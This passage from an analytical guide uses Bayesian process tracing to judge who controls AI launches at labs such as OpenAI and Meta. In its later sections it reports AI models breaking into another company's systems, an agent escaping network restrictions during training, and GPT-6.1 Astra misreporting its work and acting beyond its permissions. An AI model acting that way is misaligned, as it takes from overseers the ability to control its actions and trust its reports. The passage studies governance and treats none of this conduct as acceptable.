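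ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company policies, flagged a change to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* on 21 July 2026. The only difference was in a list of related articles, where a link to a post about the safety of long-horizon models had replaced one about teenagers' access to AI. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity and called it editorial. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that month, so a mapper who looked only at the date might have mistaken the change for a response.

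ConductAtlas saved the old version at 00:05 UTC on 18 July and the new one at 00:06 UTC on 21 July, so the edit could have happened at any time in between. The later copy was saved at 5:06 pm on 20 July in San Francisco, so the edit was made no later than 20 July in OpenAI's local time. The newly linked article is dated 20 July, so the edit was probably made that day. Where only the two copies are available, the mapper should enter both times as a range.

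On 7 September, ConductAtlas reported that the framework had "removed a reference" to OpenAI's article on the Hugging Face incident. The reference had been in the page's "Keep reading" list, which had again been updated with newer articles. The tracked page had nine sentences before the change and eight after, far too few for a governance framework. ConductAtlas was apparently tracking the web page that introduces the framework. If so, OpenAI could amend the framework itself without triggering an alert.

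Trackers also start saving documents late. ConductAtlas first saved the model card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 9 July 2026, eleven weeks after publication. It dates the last update to 6 July, whereas OpenAI's note on the card gives 24 April. A later alert in ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026), on 19 August, concerned only links to other articles. None of this helps reconstruct the card as it stood on launch day, so the mapper should save copies of the launch post, the card and the framework on the day a model comes out.

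### A complete record for GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Most of the entries below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The reported reason comes from Sharon Goldman's *Fortune* article (2026). Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, and GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
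| Date first promised | Blank for ChatGPT and Codex; "very soon" for the API, on 23 April |
| Date of each change | None |
| Launch date by access tier | Before 23 April, nearly 200 early-access partners (exact date blank); 23 April, paying subscribers in ChatGPT and Codex; 24 April, the API |
| Model card | 23 April; revised 24 April to add safeguards for the API |
| Framework version in force | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
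| Who announced | OpenAI, as a company |
| Stated reason | For the wait on the API: "API deployments require different safeguards" |
| Reported reason | Blank for the API; Goldman linked the quick succession of models to competition for enterprise customers |
| Source type | The lab's own pages, except for the reported reason (press) and the framework version (the mapper's inference from dates) |

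Sources disagree about when the API opened. Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) put it on 23 April, the same day as the subscriber launch, and The Decoder (2026) added the news to its article on 25 April. The correct date is 24 April, according to OpenAI's update note. Doolpa is only a day off, but a mapper who used its date would miss the one interesting event in the record, that OpenAI held back API access and gave safeguards as the reason. OpenAI has since edited its original announcement, but 9to5Mac, a technology news site, quoted its promise that access would come "very soon".

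The framework entry keeps later rules out of the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out five weeks after GPT-5.5 launched, so that launch can't support or contradict the link about the directors of OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI rated the model High, below Critical, for cybersecurity, so the rule about halting development of Critical models didn't apply.

According to the system card, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April. Its work ended two weeks before the launch, early enough for the results to reach whoever approved the release, though the dates don't show whether they did.

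OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 went through its "full safety and governance process" before release, a phrase that doesn't identify who reviewed or approved it. The one-day wait for the API fits the binding, advisory and ratifying maps, as well as a two-step rollout that OpenAI had planned from the start. The launch therefore doesn't test the links involving the Safety Advisory Group, and most other records won't either.

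### Delays that outsiders never see

Even careful records can mislead if the launches in them are unrepresentative. Outsiders can't see the delay of a model that the lab hasn't announced, and the lab chooses which of its other delays to publicise. It may be more willing to disclose a delay for safety tests than one caused by a shortage of servers. But it could also hide a safety delay to avoid alarming customers or regulators, so the mapper can't assume that the records always overrepresent safety delays.

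Suppose a lab plans 20 launches in a year and delays six of them. It announces three of the delays, explaining each time that its safety body objected. It does not announce the other three, two of which are to wait for servers and one to improve performance. The safety body also objects to two other launches, and leadership goes ahead with both on schedule without mentioning the objections.

| Question | Answer from the three announced delays | True answer |
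|---|---|---|
| How many launches were late? | No way to tell | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| How many of the delays were about safety? | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| How often did an objection delay the launch? | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

An outsider who collects only the announced delays will wrongly conclude that the lab delays models only for safety reasons and that its safety body has a veto. The collection will be missing the two cases in which leadership overruled the body, and those cases contradict the map in which the body's decisions are binding.

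Counting the 17 launches that seemed to go smoothly corrects part of the error, because the outsider can now see that announced safety delays affected only 3 of 20 launches, or 15 percent. But three of those 17 were late without anyone outside knowing, and two went ahead over an objection. The mapper should record all 17 as "no recorded objection", which can be revised if an insider later gives a different account.

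In this example every model eventually comes out, so the outsider can find the total, but real totals are less certain. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models from four companies between the start of 2026 and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. A count like this is a good starting point because the newspaper wasn't looking for delays when it made it, but it leaves out models that never launched. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* reported that Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners, and that model isn't among the 11.

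The total also depends on what counts as a model. Amar Ujala's list omits Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model that Google launched in the same trio, and it counts GPT-5.5 once although GPT-5.5 Pro launched with it. Either choice is defensible, but OpenAI has only 14 launches, so adding or dropping one moves a percentage by about seven points. The mapper should set the rule and the first and last dates of the period before counting. A period that starts with a well-known delay will make delays look more common than they are.

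## How far one event should shift belief

Most events in a record of launches fit more than one authority map, though not always equally well. Political scientists face the same problem in process tracing, where they explain a single case by weighing rival explanations against evidence from inside it. They can't rerun a tax reform, just as a mapper can't ask a lab to repeat a launch with a weaker safety committee.

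This example returns to the binding and advisory maps, for an imaginary lab whose safety body either can stop a launch against leadership's wishes or can only advise. All the probabilities for this lab are illustrative.

### Van Evera's four tests

In a 1997 guide for students, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted tests of evidence into four types by how passing or failing affects a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the binding map is correct.

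Straw-in-the-wind evidence shifts belief a little but doesn't settle the question. Suppose a lab delays a model and says it needs more safety work. That is somewhat more likely if a safety body can veto launches, but leadership may simply have taken good advice.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. Suppose that, according to a map, a certain body can stop launches. A launch to which it formally objects should then wait until it withdraws the objection. Such a wait is only weak evidence for the map, because a chief executive who listens to advice might wait too. A launch while the objection stands is strong evidence against the map.

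Finding a smoking gun strongly supports the hypothesis, while not finding one weakens it only slightly. Suppose someone leaks the chief executive's letter ordering a launch and the body's refusal, and the model stays unreleased. That would be hard to explain if the body only advised. If no letter leaks, the mapper learns almost nothing, because most such letters would stay private.

A doubly decisive test provides strong evidence whether a map passes or fails it. Suppose a court publishes the complete file on a launch over which the body and leadership disagreed. The same order and refusal in that file would strongly support the binding map. Their absence would count heavily against it, because a complete file should contain them if the map is right.

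The leaked letter and the court file contain the same exchange, but outsiders would not be equally likely to see it in both cases if it took place. The type of test therefore depends on the circumstances as much as on the clue.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend the form that compares two hypotheses through their odds:

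**odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio**

In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the event is under one map than under the other. P(E | H₁) is the probability of the event if H₁ is true. When the ratio is 1, the event is equally probable under both maps, and belief does not change. Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 3 to 1 are 75 per cent.

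The four tests are special cases of this ratio. Humphreys and Jacobs (2015), in *Mixing Methods*, built a Bayesian method for combining statistics with evidence from single cases. In the paper's supplement, Humphreys and Jacobs translate the older, all-or-nothing versions of the tests into probabilities. A perfect hoop test is a clue that has a probability of 1 if the hypothesis is true. A perfect smoking gun is a clue that has a probability of 0 if the hypothesis is false. Real clues fall short of both, which gives numbers like these, starting from a belief of 50 per cent in the binding map:

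| Test | Event | Probability if binding | Probability if advisory | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Delay with a stated safety reason | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 47% |
| Hoop | Launch waits until the body withdraws its objection | 0.98 | 0.60 | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | Leaked order and refusal, and no launch | 0.095 | 0.002 | 98% | 48% |
| Doubly decisive | Same exchange in a complete court file | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

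The hoop row assumes a formal objection, and the last two rows assume a disagreement. The smoking-gun figures are a tenth of the doubly decisive ones, on the assumption that one such exchange in ten leaks. If the letter appears, the leak rate cancels out of the ratio, so both rows reach 98 per cent, but the leak rate greatly affects the result if the letter doesn't appear.

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names, because evidence confirms a hypothesis by degrees and the ratio already gives the degree. The names can also make a clue sound stronger than it is. In a textbook example of a smoking gun from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, the evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio is only 4, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 80 per cent. Fairfield and Charman call that shift noticeable, but too small for the evidence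 to count as a smoking gun.

### A delay with a stated safety reason

The first case is the straw-in-the-wind test. Suppose that under the advisory map, 20 of 100 launches slip while the lab cites safety. In some of these, leadership agreed with the body's advice, and in others it wanted time for another reason but gave safety as the explanation. Under the binding map, those 20 delays still happen, and the body also stops 10 launches that leadership wanted. A delay for which the lab cites safety therefore has a probability of 0.30 under the binding map and 0.20 under the advisory map.

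The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.20, or 1.5. Even odds become 3 to 2, and belief in the binding map rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

The shift is small because the explanation comes from the lab, which has reason to cite safety whether its safety body forced the delay or leadership chose it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as "source S stated X" and asking how probable the statement is under each hypothesis. In their example, a president's adviser says that legislators accepted a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. If the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators, the adviser would have reason to tell the same story.

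### A launch that slips after leadership has committed

In the second case, leadership at another imaginary lab has publicly committed to a launch date, the safety body's objection is on record, and the launch slips. Suppose a public commitment and a recorded objection occur together in 25 of every 100 launches under either map. If the body's decisions are binding, 20 of those 25 launches slip, and in the other five the engineers satisfy the body in time. If the body is only advisory, leadership nearly always keeps its public promise, and only two slip.

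The event has a probability of 0.20 under the binding map and 0.02 under the advisory map, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Even odds become 10 to 1, and belief in the binding map rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

The total of 25 launches does not affect the result, because it is the same under both maps. Fairfield and Charman like working with ratios partly because anything equally likely under both hypotheses cancels. The result depends almost entirely on the two launches that slip under the advisory map, in which leadership promised a date, heard the objection and was persuaded to give up the date. If that happened in 10 of the 25 instead, the ratio would fall to 2 and belief would reach only 67 per cent.

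The result also depends on there being only two maps. Suppose a third map, in which the board itself stops the launch after hearing of the objection, gives the same event a probability of 0.10. If each map starts at one third, belief in the binding map rises to about 63 per cent, because the board's map also explains the slip fairly well.

Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing a hypothesis with named rivals rather than with its bare negation. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger. It is much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it.

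They make the same point with numbers, using a real case. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax subsidy that favoured the rich, and the right-wing opposition accepted the change. In Fairfield's explanation, inequality was already unusually prominent in that year's presidential race, and the right's candidate blamed the governing coalition for it. The president responded by linking the subsidy to inequality and publicly challenging the opposition to support the reform, and the opposition gave way to avoid losing votes. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another was that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005 because they held fewer of the qualifying assets. People in the governing coalition said they had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted.

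Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under the consensus one, since the party system had been the same during the earlier failures. Against the explanation about wealthy supporters, they put the ratio at only about 2, so the same interviews did little to rule it out.

### Two delays of one model

With several events, the mapper multiplies their likelihood ratios, but each probability in those ratios must be conditional on the earlier events.

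Suppose the first lab delays a model for safety, then delays the same model again for the same stated reason. The second delay is weaker evidence than the first because it is no longer surprising under either map. Repairs often overrun, so the date is likely to slip again whoever is in charge. Suppose that, given the first delay, the second has a probability of 0.60 under the binding map and 0.55 under the advisory map. Its ratio is about 1.09, and the two delays together raise belief from 50 to 62 per cent. Using the first delay's ratio of 1.5 for both would give a combined ratio of 2.25 and raise belief to 69 per cent, because it would count some of the same evidence twice.

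Treating two slips as independent causes a larger error when each slip is stronger evidence. Suppose the second lab's promised launch slips twice, and the first slip is 10 times as likely under the binding map as under the advisory map. Starting from even odds, giving the second slip the same ratio of 10 puts the odds at 100 to 1 for the binding map, or 99 per cent. But if the second slip has a probability of 0.50 under the binding map and 0.40 under the advisory map once the first has happened, the odds are 12.5 to 1, or 93 per cent. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that the binding map is wrong, putting it at 1 per cent instead of about 7 per cent.

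Earlier events can also make a later one more informative, so the mapper has to judge the later event's probability in light of what came before. Suppose that after the first delay, leadership announces that the engineers have fixed the flaw and sets a new date that it calls final. A second delay might then have a probability of 0.30 under the binding map and 0.10 under the advisory map. That ratio is 3, and the two delays together bring belief in the binding map to 82 per cent.

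Reports of events can overlap too. In the Chilean case, a finance ministry official and the former president gave similar accounts of why the opposition had given way. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, because the two men had presumably discussed the reform and shared an analysis of it. Treating the interviews as independent would have given a ratio of 100. The overlap is even clearer when five news stories are based on one company blog post, because the mapper then has only one statement from the lab.

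Two events can be dependent even if neither caused the other. Someone interviewed in December may have read a newspaper article published the previous May, even though the interview can't have influenced the article. Fairfield and Charman add that two clues can be independent under one hypothesis and dependent under another, so even researchers who look for independent sources still need to check for dependence under each hypothesis.

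The mapper can check for mistakes by updating on the same events in a different order. If the conditioning is right, the final odds will be the same. If starting with a delay gives different odds from starting with a late model card, at least one of the probabilities is inconsistent with the others.

### Changing the inputs

The examples so far began at even odds, which few real cases justify. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rules out a formal veto for its Safety Advisory Group, so someone mapping OpenAI might give the binding map a 10 per cent chance at the start. The same two events then lead to different places:

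| Belief in the binding map beforehand | After a delay with a safety reason (ratio 1.5) | After a slip despite a commitment and an objection (ratio 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 25% | 33% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |
| 75% | 82% | 97% |

A mapper who starts at 10 per cent ends up only just above 50 per cent after the second, stronger event. Humphreys and Jacobs explain why using the example of a crowd near a murder. Innocent people rarely hold smoking guns, but if almost everyone in the crowd is innocent, most of those holding one will be innocent too. Humphreys and Jacobs find that a smoking gun is most informative when prior belief is roughly between 20 and 40 per cent. The second event fits that pattern, adding 52 points from a start of 25 per cent but only 22 points from a start of 75 per cent.

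The probabilities need varying as well, because in the first case small changes to them can alter which map the delay favours. Moving each by 0.05 against the binding map makes both 0.25, and the delay then favours neither map. A slightly larger change makes it count against the binding map. Such a reversal is plausible because product teams that fear a veto may hold a model back until they are sure of approval, so a lab with a binding body could announce fewer delays than a lab with an advisory one.

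The second case holds up better. If the event's probability is halved to 0.10 under the binding map and doubled to 0.04 under the advisory map, the ratio is 2.5. The event still favours the binding map, but belief in that map falls from 91 per cent to 71 per cent. If the starting belief is also 25 per cent, the result is 45 per cent, so a sceptic could accept that the event favours the binding map and still think the map is probably wrong.

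Many weak events can replace a strong one only if the mapper can defend each ratio. Ten delays of ten different models, each with a ratio of 1.5, give odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent, if they are independent. If the true ratio is 1.2, the probability is 86 per cent. If it is 0.9, the probability is 26 per cent, and the ten delays favour the advisory map. The ten ratios all come from one guess about how labs behave, so any error in that guess enters the calculation ten times. Fairfield and Charman similarly caution that natural scientists trust an accumulation of noisy data only when they understand the errors well.

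The same calculation can show how strong the evidence must be to justify a given belief. If one postponed launch moves a mapper from 25 to 95 per cent confidence that a lab's safety body has a veto, the mapper is claiming that the postponement was 57 times as probable with a veto as without one. From a starting belief of 50 per cent, the ratio would be 19.

### Are the numbers invented?

An obvious objection is that the mapper made up 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, since nobody has counted how often safety bodies object or how often chief executives give way. Fairfield and Charman raise this objection to their own method. A physicist can derive the probability of a reading from theory and a description of the instrument, but social scientists have no comparable way to turn interviews and documents into numbers. An exact figure may hide the vagueness of the words it replaced. Zaks (2020), in *Updating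 Bayesian(s)*, criticised the Bayesian literature for lacking clear guidelines and not acknowledging the method's pitfalls.

In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book, Bennett (2022) relays Humphreys's reply that researchers have to make these judgments anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them more transparent and more reliable. The point about transparency is persuasive, since a commentator who says that a delay proves the committee has real power has assumed a high likelihood ratio without stating it. Reliability is harder to claim. Fairfield and Charman found that a day or two of intensive workshops wasn't enough to teach the method, and they warn that people's reasoning may get worse before it gets better. They also say transparency doesn't require numbers, since researchers can state their assumptions in words.

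One response is to give ranges. In the first case, the mapper might put the probability between 0.20 and 0.40 under the binding map and between 0.10 and 0.30 under the advisory map. The ratio then lies between 0.67 and 4, so belief could fall to 40 per cent or rise to 80 per cent. In the second case, ranges of 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.01 to 0.05 give ratios from 2 to 30, so belief rises to between 67 and 97 per cent. Fairfield and Charman object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number, and that ranges become awkward to calculate with when there are several hypotheses.

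Humphreys and Jacobs go further and put a probability on each possible value. Suppose the mapper thinks 0.02 and 0.20 are equally likely values for the probability of a slip like the one in the second case under the advisory map. The average is 0.11, the ratio is about 1.8, and belief rises only to 65 per cent. If the advisory map is true, the slip also makes it much more likely that 0.20 was the right figure and that leaderships give way to advice more often than the mapper had supposed. Fairfield and Charman reply that in a single case only the average affects the result, so the mapper still has to supply a number.

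Another response is to agree on a scale. Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, 10 is 10 decibels and 1,000 is 30 decibels. Several events are easier to combine on this scale because their weights are added rather than multiplied. They suggest treating 30 decibels, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation, as decisive evidence.

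On this scale, the delay with a safety reason weighs 1.8 decibels. In sound, a change of less than about 3 decibels is hard to notice. The slip after a commitment weighs 10 decibels, which is clear but far from decisive. A shared scale stops two people from using "strong evidence" to mean ratios of 4 and 400, though their estimates may still be wrong. A mapper who wants a minimum for the verdict "supported" could set it at 10 decibels before looking at the events and record the number beside the verdict.

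The most modest response is to state only the direction in which an event should shift belief. Fairfield and Charman note that people who start from different beliefs may still agree on that direction. They also suggest publishing the likelihood ratio without a final probability, so that readers can apply it to their own starting beliefs. For most launches, an outsider can defend only a direction, and for the first case even that is doubtful.

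The numbers are still useful in the mapper's working notes for locating a disagreement. Suppose one mapper thinks an advised leadership abandons a promised date in 2 of 25 disputes, and another thinks it does so in 10 of 25. After the same event, the first will be at 91 per cent and the second at 67 per cent. They disagree about how readily this leadership gives up a public promise, and its earlier launches may provide some evidence.

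If one event favours the binding map and the next favours the advisory map, the mapper needs at least a rough idea of which is stronger evidence. Fairfield and Charman expect explicit numbers to help with inference in such cases, though only moderately. They also trust the result least in these cases, because small changes in the probabilities can decide which map comes out ahead.

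## Launches postponed, cancelled or paused by the lab

A delay alone fits the binding, advisory and ratifying maps, so the mapper has to look at what else could have caused it, who decided on it and what the lab did with the extra time.

### Steps for reading a delay

1. Record the old date and who had made it public.
2. List the rival causes. Safety, quality, compute, competition, law and publicity cover most cases.
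3. Record who announced the delay and who decided on it as two separate facts.
4. Look for what changed between the old date and the new one.
5. Give each relevant link a verdict, and estimate a likelihood ratio against a named rival map.

The fourth step does most of the work, because each cause should leave different traces:

| Cause | What should change between the old date and the new one |
|---|---|
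| Safety | New tests, stricter safeguards or a retrained model |
| Quality | Better scores or fewer faults, with the same safeguards |
| Compute | New server capacity, or looser limits on use |
| Competition | A rival's launch near the old date, and new comparisons with that rival |
| Law | A filing, approval or order with a date on it |
| Publicity | An essay, hearing or share sale near the announcement, and little change in the model |

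Two or three of these causes often operate together, and the lab will usually mention the most flattering one.

The third step prevents the common mistake of inferring who decided on a delay from who announced it, which is weak evidence. A chief executive may announce a delay because he decided on it, or because the news is too important for anyone else to deliver. A head of safety may be explaining a decision that the chief executive made.

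The likelihood ratios below are rough judgments. For OpenAI, they mostly compare the binding and advisory maps of the Safety Advisory Group. The starting probability for the binding map is again 10 per cent.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, in June 2025, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). Sam Altman then wrote on X to expect it "later this summer but not June", because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". Tech.co suspected that competition was behind the delay, since Meta, DeepSeek and xAI already offered open-weight models and OpenAI needed one that could match them.

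On 11 July, California time, Altman announced a second delay. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, added, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that the company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after Altman announced the second delay.

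If a launch is late only when it misses a published date, the second delay barely counts as one. Altman had promised the model for "later this summer", and it came out on 5 August, within that period. The press had reported a launch in the week after 11 July, but Altman confirmed that date only when he withdrew it in a post. Leadership could therefore move the date without breaking a public commitment.

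OpenAI did publish evidence of extra testing. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes versions of the larger model that the company trained further to make them as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they labelled highly urgent, and ran new analyses as a result. The card doesn't date this work, so an outsider can't tell how much of it took place during the 25 days.

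OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned version generally did better than R1 on biological tasks. During the testing, two more open-weight models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested them and concluded that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier of open models by much in biology. The release became easier to justify partly because competitors had caught up, so the extra weeks could have helped OpenAI even without any change to the model.

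In the card, OpenAI credits one conclusion to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests and found that even the deliberately dangerous versions didn't reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A High rating would have been hard to reconcile with a release, because OpenAI can't add safeguards to a model that is already on other people's computers. The card doesn't show when the group met, whether it asked for the delay or who approved the launch.

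Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported those tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They left the final determination of risk to the process in the Preparedness Framework and don't mention the group in their main text.

The clearest result concerns the link that the group reviews each covered launch and sends leadership a recommendation. OpenAI published the group's conclusion on release day, so the review came before the launch, contrary to the ratifying map. A mapper might give such a statement a probability of 0.80 if the group reviews launches beforehand and 0.08 if it reviews them only afterwards, allowing for the chance that OpenAI's account is misleading. The ratio of 10 supports the first half of the link, the review. The second half, the recommendation, remains untested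 because the published conclusion was about capability, not whether to launch.

The delays are much weaker evidence about who can stop a launch. The June delay is equally likely under the binding and advisory maps, so its ratio is 1. The July delay resembles the earlier example of a delay with a stated safety reason, which had a ratio of 1.5. Here the ratio should be lower, perhaps 1.2, because even a leadership that answered to nobody would want to test a model it could never recall. Together the two delays raise belief in the binding map from 10 to about 12 per cent. The group's only recorded conclusion favoured release, so the record doesn't test whether leadership can overrule the group or whether the CEO makes the final decision.

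The card records one disagreement, in which OpenAI declined half of its outside reviewers' recommendations, including three of the most urgent. This would contradict a map in which the reviewers could dictate how OpenAI tests its models, although their recommendations concerned methods, not the launch.

### Training pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Meta

Labs rarely publish training schedules, so outsiders seldom have an original date to compare with a new one and usually learn of a training pause only if the lab announces it.

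OpenAI announced two such pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, when it was meant to prepare models for release. The company wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

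The second pause came in late September, after an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI stopped that run and paused training, evaluation and inference (the running of a trained model) involving tool use for its most capable systems. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported a pause only in training on tasks with external tools. A mapper should record the lab's own wording, since the broader pause would also interrupt work on models that had finished training.

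Neither pause tests the most obvious link, the rule that development of a Critical model halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The August hold ended four days before OpenAI publicly placed a model at the Critical level, and reports attribute the September pause to the agent's escape, not to a rating. Both events show that OpenAI can stop its own training, but the reports don't identify who gave the order, so no person or group has yet been named as the one who would carry out the rule.

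The likelihood ratio between the binding and advisory maps is about 1 for both pauses, because almost any controller would want to stop the run after a break-in or an escape. A pause that the safety staff requested and the research leadership resisted would be more useful for comparing the maps.

The evidence from Meta is thinner. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so publicity is a serious rival explanation. Safety is also a possible cause, since Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training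 company's latest AI model*. Zuckerberg's remark fits both a map in which he decides and one in which a safety team does, so its ratio is about 1. It isn't evidence about any of the OpenAI or Anthropic links.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, according to a Greek summary of the *Journal*'s report (Reporter.gr, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*). The announcement came one day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products.

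Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in telling users what it had and hadn't done. She said it also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. She told the *Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

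Jain's reasons are unusually specific for a public explanation, but they don't rule out a quality problem. A model that misreports its work is also a poor product, because customers who hand a long task to an agent need an accurate account of what it did. Jain herself said that the new model was better at finishing hard tasks and less prone to "laziness", and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its tendency to exceed its permissions.

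Legal and publicity concerns are also possible causes. Altman had endorsed calls for slower development earlier that month, and OpenAI had paused some training the week before. Reporter.gr reported that a company spokesperson promised to work with Florida and other states on AI policy. Cancelling for safety would have suited a company under that much scrutiny, although announcing it the day before the conference meant OpenAI arrived without the new model.

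The reports don't identify who at OpenAI made the decision. Rai attributes it to OpenAI, and Reporter.gr to "the company". Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, which relays CNBC's reporting, also names only OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) refers to "OpenAI's decision". KTVU comes closest to identifying a source of pressure by mentioning safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, but that doesn't show that they made the decision. In an opinion piece the next day, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. He was asking whether anyone outside OpenAI took part, and he doesn't identify who inside it decided.

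Jain could have made the final decision, since the Preparedness Framework lets the CEO designate someone to do so and nothing in these reports rules her out. It is at least as likely that she was explaining a decision by Altman. She could also have recommended the cancellation to Altman, who then approved it. The public announcement would have looked the same in all three cases.

The event therefore doesn't test the map's links involving the Safety Advisory Group, the CEO's final decision, the safety committee or the board. None of the reports mentions the group, which may have had no formal role in the decision because deception and exceeding permissions aren't among the framework's three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). The head of safety systems doesn't appear on the map drawn from the framework. A mapper could add a rival map in which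 her team sets the standard for release, and test it on later launches.

The cancellation also fits a rule that OpenAI published on 18 November, which requires a safety review before a model moves from internal use to public release. Jain told CNBC that the company wants its models to be safe at every stage but sets "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. The cancellation can't test a rule published seven weeks later, but it suggests that a similar check already existed.

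A cancellation for safety reasons is weak evidence for the binding map over the advisory map. Suppose a leadership that only takes advice from the Safety Advisory Group would cancel two of 100 planned launches for safety reasons. If the group could also force cancellations that leadership opposed, the total might be three. A safety cancellation would then be 1.5 times as likely under the binding map, and seeing one would raise belief in that map from 10 to 14 per cent.

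The same event is stronger evidence on another question, whether safety test results affect launches at all. Under a map in which test results never stop a model that is otherwise ready to sell, a cancellation with detailed safety reasons should be very rare, perhaps three in 1,000 launches. If the results do matter, the rate might be three in 100, which is ten times higher. Someone who began with even odds that test results matter would then put the probability at 91 per cent, or lower if they think OpenAI had commercial reasons to drop the model.

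### Comparing a cancellation with a short delay

A cancellation should be stronger evidence than a delay of a few weeks. A chief executive who is free to ignore advice can easily agree to wait three weeks, but would find it harder to give up a finished product on the same advice.

The earlier example of 25 disputed launches can show the difference. As before, 20 of them don't go ahead as planned if the safety body's decisions are binding, whatever the cost. If the body only advises, leadership might give way in 10 of the 25 disputes when the price is a short delay, but in only two when the price is a cancellation:

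| Outcome after an objection | Probability if binding | Probability if advisory | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of a few weeks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 18% |
| Cancellation | 0.80 | 0.08 | 10 | 53% |

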